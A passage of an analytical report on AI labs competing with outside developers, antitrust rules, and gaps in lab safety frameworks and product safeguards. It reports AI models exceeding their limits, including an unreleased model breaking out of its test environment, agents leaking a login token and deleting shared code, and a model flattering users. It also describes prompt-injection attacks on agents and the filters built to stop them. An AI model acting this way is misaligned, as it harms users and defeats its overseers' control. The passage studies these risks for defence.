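The outside developer loses $300 on this customer however good its software is. To match the lab's $50 profit, it would have to get a 70% discount on tokens or charge $550.

Moving a customer to its own tool also costs the lab $300 a month at first, because it earns $350 when the outside developer buys $500 of tokens but only $50 when the same customer subscribes. The lab might accept that because it expects to keep the customer for years, or because few people would pay $550 and it would otherwise make no sale.

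Looking only at heavy users can also overstate the squeeze. Suppose that for every heavy user there are three light ones, each of whom uses $100 of tokens at API prices. Together the four use $800, an average of $200 each, so an outside developer charging $200 with the same mix of customers would just cover its token bill. It would still have nothing left for salaries, and if its tool appealed mostly to heavy users, it would lose money quickly. An outsider would need to know how much the average subscriber uses to tell whether a real subscription squeezes competitors.

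The clearest real case is OpenClaw, a free tool that lets people run Claude and other models as agents around the clock. Users had been running it on $20-a-month Claude subscriptions and getting far more usage than $20 would normally buy. In 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover such outside tools, according to HotNews.ro's *Anthropic a trântit ușa în nas aplicațiilor ca OpenClaw*, which relays an Axios report. OpenClaw users can still run Claude, but they must pay for what they use. At Claude Sonnet 5's list price, $20 pays for 40 bug fixes of the size described earlier, and an agent running all day could easily use that up.

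Boris Cherny, the Anthropic executive who announced the change, said the company hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude. He added that it had to manage its capacity and gave priority to customers of its own products and API. The capacity problem was real, since Anthropic had already tightened usage limits, including at peak hours. It could have capped each subscriber's usage across all tools, but outside tools may also cost more to serve if they don't arrange text so that the server can reuse earlier work. Whatever the motive, subscribers can now use Claude at a flat rate in Anthropic's applications but not in OpenClaw, which gives Anthropic's tools a price advantage among heavy users of agents.

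### How customers protect themselves

The simplest protection is to buy from several labs. Cursor could stay calm about losing OpenAI because 95% of its traffic went elsewhere. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase sends prompts to cheaper models where it can. In a statement that Tunguz quotes, Coinbase says this has sometimes held its costs roughly flat while its token use grows exponentially. A company that already routes requests this way can drop a supplier without rebuilding its product.

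Open-weight models provide stronger protection, because no one can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own servers. They are also cheap. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Semafor reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, doubled in six months. But an application maker that relies on open-weight models needs someone to keep publishing good ones. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them, and some corporate customers won't use Chinese models.

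Harvey and Cursor have gone further and trained their own models to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, relays The Information's view that more developers will follow. Harvey and Cursor both started from Moonshot's open-weight models, which is far cheaper than training from scratch. Cursor claims that its Composer 2.5 is up to ten times as efficient as similarly capable models. Harvey's legal model matched Claude Opus for far less money, but both failed most of the tasks in Harvey's own test, so a better model could still outperform them by a wide margin.

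Training a model also requires computing power and money, and Cursor got much of this from SpaceX. The deal made Cursor less dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, but four months later it belonged to SpaceX, which owns another lab. Few startups will get such an offer, and those that accept one may have to give up the independence they were trying to protect.

### Do alternatives make exclusion harmless?

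Brookings argues that a refusal to supply can destroy a competitor only if the competitor has no other supplier, and that application makers currently have several. Cursor's case supports this view, since losing OpenAI would have affected about 5% of its traffic, and some of those users would have supplied their own API keys.

It is a favourable example, though, because Cursor was losing a minor supplier. Brookings describes Cursor as built largely on Anthropic's models, so if Anthropic had left instead, Cursor would have had to move far more of its users to models they hadn't chosen. The money that developers on Vercel's platform still spend on Claude suggests that many of them don't consider the alternatives good enough for their hardest work. A four-month lag behind the best model may not matter to a company that sorts invoices, but a coding tool could lose many of its customers over it,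 since they can move to the lab's own tool in an afternoon.

Customers could also lose their alternative suppliers all at once, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are entering the same business markets and each has a reason to refuse to supply the same competitors. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding startup Amp and has long bought from Anthropic, worries more about a single lab pulling ahead. He told The Information that the winner could then "push around and stomp their customers".

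A customer can respond if a lab cuts off its access, but it may not notice if the lab gives it slightly worse service. Anthropic briefly did this without notice when it limited Claude Fable 5 on some AI-development work. Switching to another supplier also doesn't protect business secrets that a partner has already shared with a lab. Some of the harm may never become visible, because investors won't fund a startup if they expect a lab to enter its market. The availability of other suppliers makes it unlikely that one lab could destroy an established application company by refusing to supply it, but it is much less help to a small company that needs the best model.

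### Competition law and a non-discrimination rule

US law generally lets a company choose its customers, even if it has a monopoly. The main precedent is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which the Supreme Court refused to use antitrust law to make a telephone company give rivals better access to its network. The court reasoned that forced sharing discourages companies from building valuable things, and that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms.

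A narrow exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of a resort's four mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell its own lift tickets to that competitor even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had ended a voluntary, profitable arrangement and seemed willing to lose money to hurt a rival. OpenAI's notice to Cursor is a little like this. But the exception applies only to companies with monopoly power or a dangerous prospect of getting it. A Menlo Ventures estimate cited by Brookings gives OpenAI 27% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 40%, and US courts rarely find a monopoly below a 50% share. OpenAI could also point to Musk's admission as a legitimate reason for the notice.

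Margin squeezes are just as hard to challenge. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to supply its rivals doesn't break antitrust law by charging them a high price, as long as its retail price isn't predatory. The hypothetical lab above would not be liable under this rule, because its $200 subscription costs only $150 to provide.

European law is stricter. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be illegal in itself. One test is whether an equally efficient competitor could cover its costs while paying the dominant company's wholesale price. A competitor paying $500 for the tokens used in a $200 product couldn't. The lab would still have to be dominant, and a 40% market share is near the bottom of the range where European authorities usually find dominance.

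Two European and British cases involve related conduct, though neither concerns a lab's refusal to sell its model. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta's terms for WhatsApp shut out competing AI assistants. Earlier that year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which had examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, decided that their partnership fell outside its merger rules. 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a major antitrust investigation if it used its lead in the API market to hold back competitors, and that prospect may deter the company even where it would win in court.

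The Vanderbilt report proposes a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers. A lab that sold a model to one maker of coding tools would have to offer it to comparable makers on comparable terms, unless it had a good reason not to. Brookings supports the idea and opposes banning labs from making applications, because the labs' skills benefit users, especially in coding. It thinks the rule would need a new law like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that Congress never passed, and doesn't expect such a law soon.

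The rule's effect would depend largely on whether the lab's own application counted as a customer. If it didn't, a lab could treat all outside developers equally badly, and neither the margin squeeze nor the OpenClaw change would necessarily break the rule. If it did, the lab would have to charge its own application the API price, which could raise the price users pay. In the earlier example of two monopolists, users paid 80 when each firm added its own margin and 60 when one firm owned both layers.

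The word "unreasonable" would also be hard to apply. A lab short of computing power has to turn some customers away, and a regulator would struggle to tell rationing from sabotage. A lab also needs to be able to drop a customer quickly if it suspects distillation or dangerous use, as OpenAI said it did with SpaceX. If the rule let labs act on suspicion alone, they could use suspicion as an excuse to cut off any competitor, but if it required proof, the model might be copied before they had it. And a rule about treating customers alike wouldn't require a lab to sell its models at all, so a lab that disliked the terms could keep its newest model for its own products, which would leave application makers worse off than they are now.

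## What do safety commitments written for models leave out when the lab ships the product?

The labs' safety frameworks cover only a short list of catastrophic risks, and usually call for a new assessment when a model becomes more capable. But a product can become more dangerous while its model stays the same, for example when the lab improves the harness, connects it to a user's email or lets it act without asking. It can also do harm well short of a catastrophe, such as making a lonely person dependent on it. The labs have other policies for some of these problems, but those policies seldom specify a point at which the lab must stop.

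### Three frameworks compared

The current texts in autumn 2026 were version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
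| Model or system? | Models and some agents | Mostly models, but one threshold depends on how people use them | Models, tested with added tools |
| Reasons for a new assessment | A new frontier model, a large gain in ability, or a major change in how people can use a model | A report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a much more capable or riskier model | The first release of a new model outside Google, or a later version with materially greater abilities |
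| What counts as deployment | Mainly release to outsiders, though the most dangerous abilities also require safeguards during development | Public release and some internal use | Release of a model to outsiders or to Google's own staff |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI considers them the area where its newest flagship is most dangerous. Google is the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends partly on whether people rely heavily on the system and give it "extensive access to sensitive assets". A company could therefore cross that threshold by giving an existing model more access.

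OpenAI's text is the oldest and will soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It hadn't announced a replacement by early November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer practices, which distinguish research in closed test environments, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

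All three companies largely judge for themselves whether they have met their own standards. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers Google's latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Any product rules built on these frameworks have the same problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, laws in California, New York and the EU draw on the frameworks, so their limits also matter outside the labs.

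### How much the harness can change a test result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. A long game produces more text than a model can use well, so context management selects which parts of the model's earlier work to show it at each step.

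The foundation uses the lower score to compare labs, because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do in a product OpenAI has designed around it. Labs testing for dangerous abilities should aim for something like the higher score. If a lab tests a model with a plain harness, finds it below a threshold and then ships it with a better harness, customers may get an ability the lab never measured.

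A harness probably matters more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a better harness raises that to 99.5%. The improvement hardly matters on a one-step question, but on a task with 50 steps that must all succeed, it raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 78%. Tests of cyber ability are likely to be sensitive to the harness because breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps. Planning a whole weapons project also takes many steps, though recalling one fact about a pathogen takes only one.

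The ARC result doesn't show that labs underestimate every dangerous ability by a third. Its games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier, and other tests may gain much less from context management. Labs also don't necessarily run their dangerous-capability tests with plain harnesses. When OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level for cyber ability, its *Safety overview* (2026) described what the model could do "with the right tools and access".

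Google makes the clearest promise to assess the systems people are likely to build from its models. It says it will seek to test the models with "appropriate scaffolding" (a suitable harness) and extra computing power. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones, to leave a margin for abilities that appear between assessments. OpenAI likewise aims to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. Anthropic commits to publishing its evaluations and their results in regular Risk Reports, but has no specific rule about harnesses.

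None of the three companies specifies how good the test harness has to be. A safety margin works only if it is larger than the improvement a better harness brings. If ARC-AGI-3 were a dangerous-capability test, an alert set ten points below the danger level would have been little use against a 37-point improvement from a better harness. A lab that makes the product can at least test the exact harness its customers will get, whereas a lab selling API access has to guess what Cursor or an attacker will build.

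Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come "from systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It concludes that a thief who stole only the model would gain less, and uses this to argue against the costliest security measures. By the same reasoning, Google should closely assess its own internal tools, which already combine the model with the workflow.

### Persuasion, dependence and bad advice

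OpenAI's first safety framework tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The second version dropped the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

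OpenAI's explanation was narrower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Under those criteria, a risk must be able to cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion usually works slowly, and its effects are hard to measure.

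OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. thezvi accepts that society also has to respond to persuasive AI, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. That seems right to me as a criticism of the new measures, which have no equivalent to the levels at which a tracked category required the company to act.

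OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. One of them is human agency, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions. But OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Its products therefore fell short of the new text on the day it came out, and nothing in the reported changes would require OpenAI to withdraw a product for that reason.

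Google's manipulation threshold wouldn't cover most of these problems either. Google calls it exploratory and defines the risk as someone misusing a model's manipulative abilities to cause large-scale harm. When users become dependent on a chatbot because they enjoy its company, no one is misusing the model in this way.

Harm of this kind can be rare and still affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which at 900 million users would be 1.35 million people. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and signs this rare are hard to count accurately. But even if the product seriously harmed only one user in 100,000 each year, that would be 9,000 people. This is within OpenAI's "thousands", but a test for dangerous abilities would probably miss it because the harm would build up over months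 of ordinary conversations.

OpenAI has begun testing for some of this outside its framework. In the same October 2025 announcement, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, it also said behaviour problems could block a launch. These changes are useful, but OpenAI has not published a level of emotional reliance at which it would have to withdraw a product.

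Anthropic leaves harms below the catastrophic level to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that changes to the policy due in November 2026 will require high-risk health, legal and financial uses to include a person with the authority to change Claude's recommendations. A hospital that builds a tool on Claude can assign a doctor to this role, but no doctor checks the answer when someone asks Anthropic's own chat app about chest pain. A usage policy mainly sets rules for customers, so it is less useful when the lab itself runs the product.

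Labs have good reasons to keep these harms out of the frameworks. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the worst risks, and a board that had to review every kind of bad advice would have less time for the risk of biological weapons. Labs can also reverse many product mistakes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a lab could still set thresholds in a separate product policy, for example by promising to withdraw a feature if signs of dependence among its users rose above a stated level.

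### New features on the same model

Suppose a lab releases an assistant in January that only answers questions, then expands what it can do without changing the model. In February the lab adds memory of past conversations. In March it adds a connector (a link to another service) that lets the assistant read the user's email. In April it lets the assistant send email without asking first.

By April, a stranger can email the user hidden instructions, and the assistant may obey them and send private information back. This attack is called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send information out. The March version could already do the first two, and the April permission made the theft possible. A review of the April change alone could easily miss the danger, because sending email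 is ordinary for an assistant.

Google reassesses later versions of a model when their abilities have grown, and normally checks for that growth after a round of training. It defines deployment as the release of a model, so adding a new connector isn't clearly a deployment. Google does promise to learn from monitoring after release, which might reveal a problem with the connector once people had started using it.

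Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, so the April assistant would not prompt one because it uses the same model as before. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports could cover the change, but each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months after publication. If a feature launched the day after the date a report describes, it could be about seven months before a report covered it.

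OpenAI has the broadest rule of the three. Its framework can apply when significant new features make an earlier assessment out of date. But OpenAI decides what counts as significant, and the rule covers only its three tracked risks. An assistant that leaked a company's payroll would do real damage without involving any of those risks. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 are similarly limited. They take place when a model moves to a new stage, so adding a connector to a product already on sale wouldn't trigger one.

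Permissions can still matter for catastrophic risks. If a model can attack well-protected systems when given the right tools and access, then granting them is part of what makes it dangerous. A lab that assessed Astra once and then widened its permissions several times would need to check whether the original safeguards were still enough.

### What a product's system card adds

OpenAI has sometimes assessed a product as a whole. In July 2025, for example, it published a system card for ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read from connected accounts. This was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High risk in biology and chemistry. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

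Much of the system card concerned protections that matter only once a model can act. The agent had to ask the user before important steps such as making a purchase, and the user had to keep watching while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI also restricted the agent's network access when it ran code, and turned off memory at launch because an attacker might use prompt injection to extract what the agent remembered. Testing the model only by asking it questions would have shown little about whether these protections worked.

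The system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, separates model safeguards from product safeguards more clearly. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful tasks and resist prompt injection. In the product, it ran the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, and turned off network access by default. OpenAI also tested whether the agent avoided destroying users' data. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for that kind of accident, which wiped the customer table in the earlier example.

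A product's system card describes the product as it was at launch, so it becomes outdated if OpenAI later turns on memory or adds connectors. OpenAI still tends to publish new reports when it releases new models. Posts listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and an update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Its safety reporting isn't limited to models, since it also published a community safety report with new protections for teenagers. A dated record of changes to memory, connectors and permissions, with the tests run before each change, would provide much of the information that is still missing.

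### ChatGPT's advertising rules

Some commitments make sense only for a product. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised the ads wouldn't influence the answers. It said it would label ads and keep them visually separate from the answers, would not show people's conversations to advertisers, and would not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend in it. It also planned to keep ads away from users under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

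According to OpenAI, ChatGPT writes its answer independently, and a separate process chooses an ad that fits the topic. Depending on the user's settings, that process may also use past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Information can therefore pass from the conversation to the ad system, but it isn't supposed to pass back into the answer.

This would prevent an advertiser from paying for a recommendation inside an answer, but advertising could still influence the model more slowly. If OpenAI trained a future model on signs that people liked a conversation or continued it, the model might learn habits that also increased ad revenue, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter. OpenAI's promise about time spent addresses part of this risk, but it concerns training, which users can't see.

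Outsiders can easily check some of the rules, such as whether ads are labeled and where they appear, but it is harder to check whether advertising influences the answers. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, then count how often an advertiser's name came up. If it appeared in 20% of answers without ads and 22% of answers with them, the researcher would need about 6,500 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible, but both groups would have to use the same model and settings. The test would also miss any influence from training, which would affect both groups equally.

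To rule that out, someone would need to see the training signals, the model's standing instructions and the records of what passes between the two systems. OpenAI's January announcement didn't name an independent auditor with that access. Anthropic's framework has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, including a ban on financial interests in the company. However, it requires a full review only in limited circumstances. Similar rules would suit advertising well, since an auditor could check the separation without publishing anything dangerous.

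### Does safety belong to the model?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another Princeton researcher (not the Kapur who co-wrote *Up the Stack*), made a more general criticism of model-based safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. The text may look just like an ordinary business email, since the danger is in the link and the sender's intentions.

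A model asked to write an email that could be used for phishing cannot reliably distinguish a criminal from an honest marketing department. Refusing all such requests would make it less useful, but fulfilling them all would help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where more information is available. For example, an email provider can see that one sender is contacting thousands of strangers and that the link leads to a fake bank website.

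Safety commitments written for models are especially likely to miss emotional dependence. A single warm reply to a lonely person may be harmless, but the same kind of reply every night for a year might not be. The company that runs the product can look for this pattern, but testing answers separately can't reveal it. Advertising and email permissions are also product decisions, so a lab can't make them safe through model training alone.

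The argument is weaker for harms that are hard to stop after the model has given its help. Email providers can block millions of phishing messages, but no comparable filter can stop a new pathogen once someone has released it. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with making one, so refusing such requests rarely inconveniences ordinary users. The refusal also applies in every application built on the model, which is valuable because an attacker who can choose between applications will choose the one with the weakest protections.

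Even for biological weapons, the labs also rely on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic plans to use classifiers, which are separate filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, and to give trusted users special access. It can apply these safeguards to API customers as well as to its own products. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. It makes sense to measure what a model could do at its most dangerous, then put each safeguard where it works best.

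A July 2026 incident at OpenAI supports both sides. During testing, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No customer had used the model, so rules that applied only to finished products would have come too late. But the test environment failed to contain the model, and OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training runs of its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing power. A better estimate of the model's abilities might have led OpenAI to turn the monitoring on, but the monitoring would have been a safeguard outside the model.

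## Does owning the application give a lab better control over misuse and accidents?

A lab can do more to prevent harm in its own application than in one that another company builds on its model. It designs the permission screen, sees how a person uses the product over time and can block that person without cutting off anyone else. But the lab can also apply many of the controls that work against criminals through its API. The safeguard that users see most often, a request to approve the agent's next step, does little because people approve almost everything. Business customers also resist monitoring, partly because the lab may compete with them.

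### Controls by sales route

When someone misuses an agent, the user wants the harm, so asking that user for permission is pointless. In an accident, the agent does something its user didn't intend, such as deleting the wrong files, and a question at the right moment could prevent it. Who can apply each control depends on how the model reaches the user:

| Control | Lab's own application | Direct API | Model resold by a cloud company | Open weights |
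|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the user | Lab sees each account and its history | Lab knows the developer, but usually not the developer's users | Cloud company knows the buyer | Anyone can download the model |
| Keeping logs | Lab keeps them, with exceptions for some businesses | Lab keeps them unless the customer has a no-storage agreement | Cloud company often stores them | Whoever runs the model decides |
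| Asking before an action | Lab designs the request | Developer designs it | Customer designs it | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Isolating the agent | Lab can build isolation in | Developer's job | Customer's job | Job of whoever runs the model |
| Changing safeguards at once | Model, filters and harness | Model and filters | Model and filters, sometimes with the cloud company's help | Only in new versions |
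| Closing accounts | One person or organisation | A developer, along with all its users | Lab may need the cloud company's help | Impossible once someone has a copy |

A request for an agent to look for weaknesses in a company's network could come from an employee doing their job or from a criminal. In its own application, the lab can compare the request with the account's history. If the request comes through an independent coding tool, the lab may see only another message from the tool's maker, a customer that serves thousands of people. The maker can attach an anonymous code for each user, but only the maker knows who the users are. An account with the lab doesn't prove much about who someone is either, since a criminal can open one under a false name. Labs check people more closely in their approved-user programmes for cyber abilities, and they can run those programmes without owning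 the application.

Logs matter because a single request often looks harmless. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion may be visible only when its filters can examine many requests together. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, then spent about ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning the targets.

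These cases show that a lab can investigate and stop misuse of its own product. But the attackers had already broken into some of their targets before Anthropic stopped them, and Claude Code had given them a ready-made agent. Direct API customers' requests also pass through Anthropic's servers, so it might have caught the same people if they had used the API instead, but neither report compares the two routes.

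A lab can change its own product quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Speed is useful because some abilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A lab can also respond quickly when another developer's application uses a model the lab hosts, but the developer's harness may need fixing too, and only the developer can do that.

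Selling through other companies slows changes even when the lab wrote the application. On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace most permission requests. The change took effect a week later for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. It stayed optional for large organisations, API customers and people using Claude Code through a cloud company, and Anthropic expected to need about another month to make it the default for them. The delay also protected customers by giving their administrators time to review the change.

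Closing an account is the bluntest control. Anthropic's terms for education customers let it end access "at any time at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse. This causes little disruption when the account belongs to one person. If a developer serves thousands of users through the API and one is a criminal, closing the developer's account would cut off everyone else too, so the lab would normally ask the developer to deal with that user first. Either way, the person can open a new account or switch to an open-weight model.

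### How often people check what they approve

An agent with access to someone's mail, files and payment card can do harm that a chatbot can't. According to CBS News, Anthropic's prospectus warns that models could act against a user's original intent, for example by gaining access to third parties' systems. Less dramatic accidents have already happened at Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from an internal log, including an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster and others that deleted shared copies of code or tried to change a live database.

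Claude Code was originally meant to prevent such accidents by asking users first. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the standard setting required approval for every file change and command. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since a careful user will approve 97% of requests if 97% are for harmless steps. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, which suggests that they look at those more closely. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

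A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more other requests. The decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

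The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. It could also be too high, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

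Many users don't even see the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at one of its customers says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." The same engineer often has three or four agents working at once, which would be hard to do while reading every command.

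Isolation works even when nobody is paying attention, because an agent in a sandbox can't delete files outside it. But it takes work to maintain, since each new ability needs its own configuration, and a task that requires the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A general agent like Claude Code often needs both. An independent company's invoice-sorting tool may need neither, so it can be safer than the lab's product even though the company has no control over the model.

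### Replacing the user with a filter

Claude Code's auto mode uses two filters. One scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it. The other checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't get a bad action approved. If this filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

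Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the study's 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Using both checks would have stopped only six more, which the testers refused but auto mode let through.

The filter did less well on real mistakes in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the filter missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, doesn't give permission to overwrite its shared history. The filter also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, which seems a small drawback.

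Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on a two-week trial, later tested the filter against attacks designed to get past it. The filter's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic hadn't seen some of the attacks, so it couldn't have tailored the filter to them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and with auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. The agent had caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the study, because people chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often each mode produced them.

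In the study, testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and the filter let through 11%. Auto mode would therefore do more harm than manual approval only if it led agents to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands. That seems unlikely if agents do the same work as before, but auto mode is meant to change how people use them. Anthropic says it makes its models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. People may also give an agent riskier jobs if they believe something else is checking it.

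Anthropic designed this safeguard, chose most of the tests and published the results, and it profits when people use Claude more. It disclosed some awkward findings, including the 17% miss rate, and acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually checked every action. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. But Anthropic can decide without any outsider's agreement when the filter is good enough to become the default.

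Independent companies can build similar filters. The engineer who disliked clicking had already built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a colleague for review, but dropped it when auto mode came out. Anthropic's advantage is its records of many real mistakes to test against, which a small tool maker would take much longer to collect.

### Hostile text in web pages

Labs have published more about prompt injection than about most other product risks. Anthropic's own tests in August 2025 produced the first figures for Claude for Chrome, its browser agent. Across 123 cases based on 29 scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% with them, so Anthropic began with a trial among a limited group of users. In November it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different browser test.

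The newest comparison covers coding agents with a browser attached. Trajectory Labs ran it for Anthropic on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available on 17 July 2026, using 72 scenarios and trying each one ten times:

| Agent and model | Permission setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
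| Claude Code with the same models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |

Claude did almost as well without auto mode as with it, so nearly all of its resistance in this test came from the model. An independent company that bought the same model would get most of that protection too. The product mattered much more for Codex, where automatic review prevented about 70% of the attacks that had worked with full access. Owning the application therefore seems to help most when the model is easy to mislead.

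Attacks could still work sometimes, even though none succeeded in the test. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. But repeats of the same scenario aren't independent, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, attacks might sometimes succeed in as many as 4% of comparable ones. An agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day could encounter hostile text often enough for even a small failure rate to matter.

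The comparison with OpenAI is less certain than it looks, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before the results came out. Both agents also used a browser connection made by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. But the attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, which should have made the test harder for Claude if it favoured either side. They also didn't adapt their methods to the newest model, as real attackers can. The drop from 23.6% to zero overstates how much safer these agents have become, because each test used different attacks.

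### Customers who don't want logs

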